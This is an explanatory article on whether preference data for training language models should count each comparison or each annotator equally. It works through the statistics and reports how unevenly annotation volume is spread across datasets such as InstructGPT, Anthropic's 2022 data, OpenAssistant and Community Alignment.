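# Weighting human preference data by volume or by person when participation is unequal

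## How models are trained on human comparisons

Weighting human preference data means deciding how much each person's choices count when developers train a language model on them. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates a continuation, the response. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. After that, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose.

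Training a model only to predict text would give it the wrong target. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should have information about the misconception, but nobody wants half of its answers to assert it. Choices between responses let developers mark which of the model's possible outputs people want. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this as a core reason why such data works so well.

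### Comparison records and the people who supply them

A comparison is one person's recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of compound interest for a twelve-year-old. One response describes a jar of coins, the other gives the formula, and the person chooses the first. The record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Anyone whose choices enter the dataset is called an annotator, whether they are a paid rater, a volunteer or a user of a product.

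Some datasets include a fourth item, an identifier for the annotator. The standard record defined by Rafailov and colleagues does not include one, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the people who build preference models often cannot observe who made a choice. Without an identifier, nobody can tell whether a thousand records came from a thousand people or from one.

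The record also leaves out most of what the annotator thought. The chosen response is only the better of the two shown, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each answer to a simple choice before training, so strong and slight preferences were recorded the same way.

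One task can produce many comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this type. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking implies a choice for every pair in it, so a ranking of four produces six comparisons and a ranking of nine produces thirty-six. Comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfitted, matching the training examples at the expense of new ones. The team therefore processed each ranking as a unit and averaged over its pairs, so that a ranking of nine did not count six times as much as a ranking of four. This gives each ranking equal weight, but an annotator who completed a hundred rankings would still have a hundred times the weight of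 an annotator who completed one.

OpenAI hired about forty contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to annotate data for InstructGPT. The contractors had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the team accepted no more than 200 from any one user account, which limited each customer's influence on the questions. The contractors judged which answers were better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

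Professional workforces still generate the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert, whose account runs to 2026. A small contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars, and the data arrives over about six weeks. Product users also supply comparisons. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they prefer, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user selects. Members of the public also volunteer choices on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site for comparing models. Companies train on such choices in some applications and only use them to evaluate models in others. Many teams replace some or all of the human choices with judgments from another AI system, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models.

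### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices, developers need a rule that links a choice to some measure of how good each response is. A popular rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports players from the results of their matches. For language models, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the chance that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

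$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the jar of coins has a reward of 2 and the formula a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the jar will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give about 0.73.

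The formula assigns each response one reward, regardless of who is choosing. A figure of 73% could mean that every annotator leans mildly towards the jar, or that 73% of the choices came from people who always prefer the jar and the rest from people who never do. The formula gives the same rewards in both cases. Shirali and colleagues describe using a single set of rewards for everyone as an assumption of homogeneous preferences, and they prove that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Fang and colleagues also point out that no set of rewards can reproduce a pattern in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

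Annotators often disagree, even in a small team working from shared instructions. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

In the older of the two main methods, the developers begin by fitting a reward model. This is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and gives out one number, the reward. Developers often build it from the supervised fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that produces the number. For each comparison they compute the rewards of the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, work out the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made, and take the negative logarithm of that probability. The average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is the quantity that training reduces:

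$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This kind of quantity is called a preference loss. If the rewards are 2 for the jar and 1 for the formula, each comparison in which the annotator chose the jar adds 0.31 to the total before averaging, and each in which the annotator chose the formula adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step until the average stops falling, which produces the rewards that best fit all the choices together.

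The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model standing in for the annotators. The language model in training is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with higher scores. A penalty, scaled by the parameter beta ($\beta$), grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way,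 with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is complicated to run. It needs a separate reward model, a policy that keeps generating text throughout training, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the same comparisons without the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

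$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, this policy takes the probability that the reference policy gives to a response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation also works in reverse, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

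$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What is left is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains the policy and the reference policy and no separate reward. Developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly. For each response they divide its probability under the policy in training by its probability under the reference policy, and take the logarithm:

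$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss, which training reduces, depends on the difference between this number for the chosen response and for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
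- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") response.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives to a response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which stays fixed. DPO measures from it how far the policy has moved.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference policy.
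- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference policy. The fraction in $g_\theta$ is then 1 for both responses and its logarithm is 0, so the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 0.5 and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the jar response and halves that of the formula response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice rises to 0.53, and the loss for that comparison falls to 0.63.

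A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy it started from. To match annotators who choose the jar 73% of the time, the number inside $\sigma$ must reach 1. This requires the odds of the jar against the formula to grow about sevenfold from their value under the reference policy if $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 22,000-fold if $\beta$ is 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a documentation page from an AI company, describes higher values of $\beta$ as more conservative.

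At each step, training raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The change is larger when the policy, relative to the reference policy, still favours the rejected response, and smaller when it already ranks the two correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a single-turn dialogue. Developers now treat DPO as one of several interchangeable methods within longer training programmes, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*.

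### No term for the annotator

Both losses are averages over comparisons. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, each contributes one of the 1,000 terms, and neither formula includes a variable for the person who made the choice. The RLHF Book's code computes the DPO loss in a few lines from the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference policy. It does not use an annotator identifier, even if the dataset has one. DPO gives some comparisons a larger push than others, but the size of the push depends on the policy's current error, so the same choice on the same pair would get the same push regardless of who made it.

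Weighting by volume and weighting by person give the same result if every annotator supplies the same number of comparisons, since an average over comparisons is then also an average over people. They also give the same result if everyone has the same preferences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that conventional DPO methods assume uniform preferences, which often skews a model towards the majority's preferences. But the majority in the formula is a majority of comparisons, which a few very active people can supply on their own. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in preference learning, states without giving figures that high-volume annotators dominate the data for RLHF.

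Suppose one annotator supplied 900 of the 1,000 comparisons and likes long answers, while ten others supplied ten each and like short ones. Should the model favor long answers, as most of the comparisons do, or short ones, as most of the annotators do?

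## Averaging over comparisons and averaging over people

The result of aggregating preference data depends on whether developers count comparisons or people. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, which contains the *Whose?* chapter, contrasts volume-weighted aggregation, which counts every contribution once, with equal-weight aggregation, which counts every person once. A third rule gives groups of people chosen shares. The textbook's example is an AI assistant for a conference at which 5,000 reviewers assess 10,000 papers. The assistant learns from past reviews, and senior reviewers have written more of them, so its developers must choose between counting reviews and counting reviewers.

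### Three ways to weight the same data

In a smaller, invented example, five annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B. One annotator supplies 80 comparisons and prefers A 90% of the time. The other four supply 5 comparisons each and prefer A 30% of the time. These percentages are the rates at which each person would choose A over many such comparisons, since 30% of 5 is not a whole number. In a real dataset, the comparisons would cover many prompts, and A and B would stand for two kinds of answer, such as long and short.

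Let $n$ be the number of annotators, $N_i$ the number of comparisons that annotator $i$ supplies (the annotation volume), and $p_i$ the rate at which annotator $i$ prefers A. Volume weighting counts every comparison the same:

$$P_{\text{volume}} = \frac{\sum_i N_i\,p_i}{\sum_i N_i} = \frac{80 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.3}{100} = 0.78$$

Equal weighting counts every annotator the same:

$$P_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i = \frac{0.9 + 4 \times 0.3}{5} = 0.42$$

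On the same data, A has a clear majority under the first rule and loses under the second. To weight people equally, developers multiply each comparison by $1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of comparisons that person made. A comparison by the busy annotator then has a weight of 1/80, and one by any of the others has a weight of 1/5, 16 times as much.

Group weighting starts from a share $s_g$ for each group $g$, usually the group's share of some population, and combines the groups' averages $P_g$ in those proportions:

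$$P_{\text{group}} = \sum_g s_g\,P_g$$

Suppose the busy annotator is a senior reviewer and the other four are junior. In a simulation of the conference, Stanford uses shares of 30% for seniors and 70% for juniors. With those shares, A gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. Developers who use this rule must also decide how to average within each group. If they weight every comparison equally, a very active junior reviewer can dominate the junior group, just as a very active annotator can dominate a whole dataset. In these formulas, $P_g$ weights each person in a group equally.

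| Rule | Weight of one comparison by annotator $i$ | What the average describes | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | $1$ | The choices in the dataset | 0.78 |
| Equal weighting | $1/N_i$ | The people who made the choices | 0.42 |
| Group weighting | $s_g/(n_g N_i)$, where $n_g$ is the number of annotators in the group | A wider public, if the annotators in each group resemble the rest of that group | 0.48 |

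### Whom each average describes

Each number is the probability that a randomly drawn comparison favours A, under a different way of drawing it. If all 100 comparisons are equally likely to be drawn, the probability is 0.78. If we first pick one of the five people and then one of that person's comparisons, it is 0.42. Group weighting corresponds to picking a group according to its share, then a person in the group, then one of that person's comparisons, which gives 0.48.

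Volume weighting measures how often A won across all comparisons. A company may want to know this if each comparison comes from an occasion on which someone used its product, and if people who use the product more also rate more. Equal weighting measures how strongly the average annotator leans towards A.

People who supply no comparisons have no influence on either the average over comparisons or the average over people. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, make this point about medical data: a patient with no recorded measurements affects neither the average over measurements nor the average over patients. Weighting people equally can raise the influence of someone who rated five responses, but not of someone who rated none.

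Group weighting can represent users who rate nothing only if the annotators in a group resemble its other members. If junior reviewers who rate responses have different preferences from junior reviewers who do not, 0.48 is the wrong figure for the conference as a whole. Nobody could detect the error from the dataset, because it has no record of what the reviewers who rated nothing prefer.

### When unequal participation changes the average

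In the example, the volume-weighted share exceeds the equal-weighted share by 0.36. A short derivation shows where this gap comes from. Let $\bar N$ be the mean number of comparisons per annotator and $\bar p$ the mean preference rate, which is the same thing as $P_{\text{equal}}$. The total number of comparisons is $n\bar N$, so

$$P_{\text{volume}} - P_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i\,p_i}{\bar N} - \bar p = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i\,p_i - \bar N\,\bar p}{\bar N} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N_i, p_i)}{\bar N}$$

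The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. For each annotator, take the distance of $N_i$ from its mean, multiply it by the distance of $p_i$ from its mean, and average the products over all the annotators. The mean volume here is 20 and the mean preference rate is 0.42. The busy annotator is 60 above the first and 0.48 above the second, which gives a product of 28.8. Each of the others is 15 below the first and 0.12 below the second, which gives 1.8. The five products add up to 36, their average is 7.2, and 7.2 divided by 20 is 0.36. (The average must divide by the number of annotators. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that, which would give 9 here and a gap that is too large.)

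Unequal participation alone does not make the two averages differ. Suppose the busy annotator still supplies 80 of the 100 comparisons but prefers A half the time, and the other four prefer it at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both rules give 0.5, because the busy annotator's rate equals the average of the others. The covariance between volume and preference is zero here, as it is when all annotators supply equal volumes or have identical preferences.

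Volume weighting can also give the lower result. If the busy annotator preferred A 30% of the time and the other four preferred it 90% of the time, volume weighting would give 0.42 and equal weighting would give 0.78.

The size of the gap depends on three things, which appear when the covariance is written as a product:

$$P_{\text{volume}} - P_{\text{equal}} = \rho \times \frac{\sigma_N}{\bar N} \times \sigma_p$$

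Here $\rho$ is the correlation between volume and preference rate, $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the volumes and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the preference rates. In the original example, $\rho$ is 1, $\sigma_N$ is 30, the mean volume is 20 and $\sigma_p$ is 0.24, so the gap is 1 × (30/20) × 0.24 = 0.36. If $\rho$ were 0.1 and the other values stayed the same, the gap would be 0.036.

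All of these quantities except the spread of the volumes depend on the question, so a small gap on one question does not guarantee a small gap on another. For example, busy annotators could have unusual tastes in how long answers should be but ordinary tastes in how polite they should be. The choice of rule would then affect the length of the model's answers but not their politeness.

### Informative cluster size

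Statisticians had studied this problem in medicine long before anyone trained language models on comparisons. Medical data often come in clusters, such as the teeth in one patient's mouth or the pups in one litter, and clusters differ in size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, credit a definition to Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg in 2001 and to Williamson, Datta and Satten in 2003, among others. Leaving aside other variables, cluster size is uninformative if

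$$E(Y_H \mid N) = E(Y_H)$$

where $N$ is the size of a cluster and $Y_H$ is the outcome for one randomly chosen member of it. In words, knowing how large a cluster is does not help to predict the outcome. If it does help, cluster size is informative.

In dental data, for example, patients who have lost teeth tend to have worse ones left, so averaging over all teeth makes a population's teeth look healthier than averaging over patients does. In preference data, each annotator is a cluster whose members are that annotator's comparisons, and the outcome is whether the annotator chose A. Volume is informative if annotators who make many comparisons tend to choose differently from those who make few.

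Seaman and colleagues distinguish inference about all members, to which each cluster contributes in proportion to its size, from inference about "a typical member of a typical cluster". These correspond to volume weighting and equal weighting, respectively. The two agree when cluster size is uninformative and usually differ when it is informative. They can still agree by coincidence. For example, if the least and the most active annotators liked A and those in between liked B, the covariance between volume and choice could be zero even though volume would help predict the choice. To make inferences about the typical member of a typical cluster, Williamson and colleagues weighted each cluster's contribution by $1/N$, the inverse of its size. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains that the weights in every cluster then add up to 1.

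*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented trial to show how far the two averages can differ. In these trials, researchers assign whole clusters, such as hospitals, schools or villages, to a treatment. Three of the clusters in the example have 10 participants each and a treatment effect of 5. The other three have 100 participants each and an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 over participants and 3 over clusters, and both figures are correct. The first measures how well the treatment works for the average participant, and the second how well it works in the average cluster.

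The formulas also apply to preference data, but there the clusters are people and the smaller units are comparisons. In a hospital trial, the smaller units are patients, so averaging over them counts people equally. A medical researcher's good reason for counting every patient once therefore doesn't justify a developer counting every comparison once.

A compromise between the two rules estimates neither average. Kahan and colleagues show that two popular methods of analysing trials can miss both averages when cluster size is informative, and that a larger trial does not help. These methods give each cluster a weight that depends on its size and on how alike its members are. In the running example, a developer might weight each annotator by the square root of $N_i$ to limit the influence of the busiest. A's share would then be 0.60, which is neither the share of choices nor the average over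 people. Units other than comparisons and people can also be given equal weight. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for such trials, mentions one-month periods, and the InstructGPT team used rankings.

### Two real comparisons of the averages

In a medical trial called TRIGGER, some results differed by more than 10% between the two averages, according to *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*. In all of these cases, the effect was smaller in the average over clusters, whereas chance should have produced differences in both directions. A small simulation suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation but could not exclude it. The paper found no formal test for informative cluster size and recommends calculating both averages and comparing them. Developers could do the same with preference data in a few lines of code if the dataset has annotator identifiers.

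Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Position*, using data about language models, and found that the two averages were close. They were studying whether people give stable answers, using PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. They sorted the cases into four categories by likely cause and calculated the average difference between scores twice, first counting every case equally and then counting every annotator equally.

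| Category | Cases | Mean over cases | Mean over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 34.96 | 33.17 |

The two means differ by less than one point in every category, so Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the mean over cases in their main results. The last category has only one case, so its two means must be equal. Over all 44 cases the gap is 1.8 points, which by the covariance formula means that annotators with more cases tended to have larger differences between their scores. The decimals may be unreliable, because the four category means, weighted by number of cases, average 34.6 rather than 34.96, a discrepancy about as large as the differences within categories.

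The comparison shows that the choice of rule can matter very little. But it measures the size of people's inconsistencies, and only in cases where they were inconsistent. It gives no evidence on whether annotators who supply many comparisons prefer the same responses as those who supply few.

### Majority votes, reliability and the worst-off

Some datasets have several people judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. This gives each person who judges a pair an equal vote on it, but not an equal number of votes across the dataset. An annotator who judges 80 pairs votes 16 times as often as one who judges 5. If only one person judges each pair, taking the majority changes nothing.

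A majority vote also discards the size of the majority. Suppose all five annotators in the running example judged every pair, each choosing independently at their usual rate. Their volumes would be equal, so A would get 42% of the individual choices under either rule. But A would win the vote on only about 32% of the pairs. A model trained on the winners would therefore learn from data that understates the annotators' support for A.

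Weighting by reliability gives more influence to people whose answers are consistent, so two annotators who supply the same number of comparisons can have different weights.

Equal weighting does not protect minorities either, because a large group can still outvote a small one. In its review of the conference assistant, Stanford lists people with minority or interdisciplinary perspectives among those who lose when every annotator has one vote. A rule for protecting the worst-off is based on how well the model serves each group. Stanford suggests making the model as useful as possible overall while keeping its quality for every group above a minimum, for example by requiring at least 90% for each group instead of aiming for an average of 95%.

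In the running example, B has the majority under equal weighting. A model that always gave B would match the busy annotator's preference only 10% of the time and the other four annotators' 70% of the time. A model that always gave A would match the busy annotator 90% of the time and the others 30%. The lowest match rate is highest when the model gives each response half the time, which would match everyone 50% of the time. This result does not depend on how many comparisons each person supplied or how many people share each preference.

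### Bias relative to a target

A table in the Stanford textbook rates volume weighting as low in variance and high in bias, equal weighting as higher in variance and low in bias, and group weighting as medium in variance and low in bias. A rule's variance is how much its result would vary by chance if the annotators made their choices again. Equal weighting tends to have higher variance because it relies heavily on people who supplied only a few comparisons. If every choice in the running example is independent, the standard deviation of A's share is 3.4 percentage points under volume weighting, 8.2 under equal weighting and 7.2 under group weighting with 30% seniors. This order matches the table, but other group shares can change it. With 10% seniors, group weighting depends even more on the four juniors' 20 comparisons, and its standard deviation rises to 9.2 points, the highest of the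 three.

A rule's bias is the difference between its average result and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Kahan and colleagues call that quantity the estimand and argue that researchers should specify it before choosing a method. In their invented trial, 1.4 is an unbiased estimate of the effect on the average participant but has a large bias as an estimate of the effect in the average cluster. Likewise, no one can tell which rule for weighting preference data is biased until developers have named the target population, which is the set of people whose preferences the model should reflect, or have said that they want to reproduce the recorded choices instead. The following table gives each rule's error in percentage points for three possible targets in the running example.

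| Target | Volume weighting | Equal weighting | Group weighting (30% seniors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 recorded choices (0.78) | 0 | −36 | −30 |
| The five annotators (0.42) | +36 | 0 | +6 |
| A public with 30% seniors (0.48) | +30 | −6 | 0 |

The textbook rates volume weighting as high in bias, which is correct for the second and third targets but wrong for the first. It rates equal weighting as low in bias, but whether that is correct depends on who the annotators are. Equal weighting puts A's share 6 points too low for the wider public because seniors make up 20% of the annotators and 30% of that public. If seniors made up 80% of the public, A's true share would be 0.78, and equal weighting would be 36 points too low.

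## How unequal participation is, and why

The more annotators vary in how much they annotate, the further a volume-weighted result can be from an equally weighted one. In the formula for the gap between the two, this variation is the standard deviation of the annotation volumes divided by their mean. Papers about preference datasets tend to report simpler figures, such as the number of annotators or the share of the data that came from the busiest ones. Readers can still use these figures to calculate limits on how concentrated the data can be.

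### Measuring concentration

The easiest measure to understand is the share of comparisons supplied by the top contributors. In the running example, the busiest fifth of the annotators is one person, who supplied 80% of the comparisons. This measure doesn't show how volumes vary within the top group or within the rest.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes account of every annotator. It is the average difference between the volumes of two annotators, divided by twice the mean volume:

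$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |N_i - N_j|}{2n^2 \bar N}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone supplies the same amount and comes close to 1 if one person out of very many supplies everything. In the running example, the busy annotator differs from each of the other four by 75 comparisons. The double sum counts each of these pairs twice, so it equals 600. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, so the coefficient is 0.6.

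The effective number of annotators is the number of equally active annotators whose data would be as concentrated as the actual data:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i N_i\right)^2}{\sum_i N_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80^2 + 4 \times 5^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{6{,}500} = 1.54$$

Five people took part, but the data is about as concentrated as if one and a half people had shared the work equally. This measure connects directly to the gap between the two averages, because

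$$\frac{\sigma_N}{\bar N} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

The correlation between volume and preference is at most 1, so the gap between the volume-weighted and equal-weighted shares is at most this square root times the spread of people's preference rates. In the running example, the correlation is exactly 1, so the gap of 0.36 equals that limit.

The effective number also depends on the size of the workforce, unlike the other two measures. With 100 annotators in the same proportions as the original five, 20 people would supply 80 comparisons each and 80 people would supply 5 each. The busiest fifth would still supply 80% of the data and the Gini coefficient would still be 0.6, but the effective number would rise to 30.8. No one would supply more than 4% of the comparisons, so one person with unusual tastes could have little effect on the result. The 20 busy people could still change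 it a lot if they had similar tastes.

A published top share is not enough to calculate the effective number, but it does give an upper limit. Suppose $k$ of $n$ annotators supplied a share $S$ of the data. The effective number is highest if those $k$ people divided their part equally and everyone else divided the remainder equally, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{\dfrac{S^2}{k} + \dfrac{(1-S)^2}{n-k}}$$

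### Crowdworkers at Anthropic in 2022

For Anthropic's early paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers in the United States chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Most of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The most prolific workers, roughly 20 people, produced about 80% of the data.

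By the formula above, the effective number of annotators was at most 31, even if thousands of others supplied the remaining 20% of the data. It would be lower if some of those 20 annotators did much more than others. The paper does not specify whether the 80% refers to the data collected by the time of this check or to the final set of about 162,000 comparisons, so the final concentration may differ.

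The harmlessness part of the data came from red teaming, in which workers tried to make a model produce harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports 38,961 such attempts by 324 workers, about 50 of whom made about 80% of the attempts. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 attempts each and the others about 30, so the effective number of workers is at most about 77. These figures count attempts, each of which could contain several comparisons, so they are only a rough guide to how concentrated the comparisons are.

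The researchers checked whether the busiest workers had distorted their findings about which models were easiest to attack. The main results did not change significantly after they controlled for prolific workers and for large differences in skill. High concentration therefore did little harm to this result, which was about how often attacks succeeded. But a preference model trained on the same people's choices could still be sensitive to who they were.

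### Volunteers at OpenAssistant in 2023

In the OpenAssistant project, volunteers built a public dataset for training chatbots. They wrote prompts and replies, then rated and ranked one another's work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each.

Contributions varied widely around the average. Kilcher and colleagues write that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. They show the distribution in a chart but give no percentage for the top contributors in the main text. They also warn that the values and interests of the more engaged users are probably over-represented, and call for research on the effects.

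Volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had written, so the busiest people could influence a model trained on this data by supplying many of the replies as well as many of the rankings. When several people ranked the same replies, the project merged their rankings with a voting method, which limited each person's influence on any one set of replies but not across the whole dataset.

### Newer datasets and InstructGPT

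MultiPref, a 2024 dataset, has 10,461 pairs of responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 people judged the pairs, and each pair received four judgments, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. That is an average of 184 judgments per person, but the average does not show how unequally the work was divided.

Indirect evidence suggests that some MultiPref annotators judged very few pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator was and finds a long tail of people with extremely low scores, most of whom had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. MultiPref includes annotator identifiers, as *RE-PO* (2025) notes, so anyone with the dataset can calculate the top share, the Gini coefficient and the effective number.

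The data a researcher trains on can also be more or less concentrated among a few annotators than the published dataset it comes from. To test smaller training sets, *ResponseRank* sorted the MultiPref comparisons by annotator and added one annotator's whole set after another until there were enough, because its method needed several comparisons from each person. A training set with 10% of the comparisons would therefore come from something like 10% of the annotators, or about 23 people, whereas a random 10% of the comparisons would come from many more.

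Community Alignment, a larger dataset from 2025, appears to be much less concentrated than Anthropic's early data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations (67 comparisons), and the busiest completed 249. At least half completed 26 or more, so the busiest person supplied at most about 0.5% of the conversations. Even the most unequal distribution that fits the median and the maximum gives an effective number above 600.

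PRISM (2024) shows how a study can prevent unequal volumes. It asked every participant for six conversations and collected 8,011 from about 1,400 people, an average of between five and six each. InstructGPT reports about forty contractors, so the effective number cannot have been higher than about forty, however evenly they shared the work.

| Dataset | Annotators | What is known about volumes | Effective number |
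|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness (2022) | More than 20 | About 20 people supplied about 80% | At most 31 |
| Anthropic, red teaming (2022) | 324 | About 50 people made about 80% of attempts | At most about 77 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Size of the workforce | At most about 40 |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,500 | A few power users supplied a significant proportion | Unknown |
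| MultiPref (2024) | 227 | Average of 184 judgments | At most 227 |
| PRISM (2024) | About 1,400 | Five or six conversations each | Close to the headcount |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | Median 26 conversations, maximum 249 | Above 600 |

The limits for Anthropic and Community Alignment differ by a factor of about 20, so paid annotation does not have to be highly concentrated. High concentration may be common where nobody acts to prevent it. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) studied crowdworkers who described images, answered questions about them and checked other people's work. In each task, the busiest 20% of workers did 89% to 92% of the work. Many preference datasets have used the same kind of online workforce, although the workers in this study were not choosing between responses from a language model.

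Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are from 2022 and describe projects that are small by the standards of 2026. Developers now buy comparisons from specialist vendors, so these figures are weak evidence about the data behind current models.

### Feedback from product users

A product's users can give feedback without being hired. On Arena, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. By early 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. With that average, almost everyone could have voted two or three times, or a small group could have cast most of the votes.

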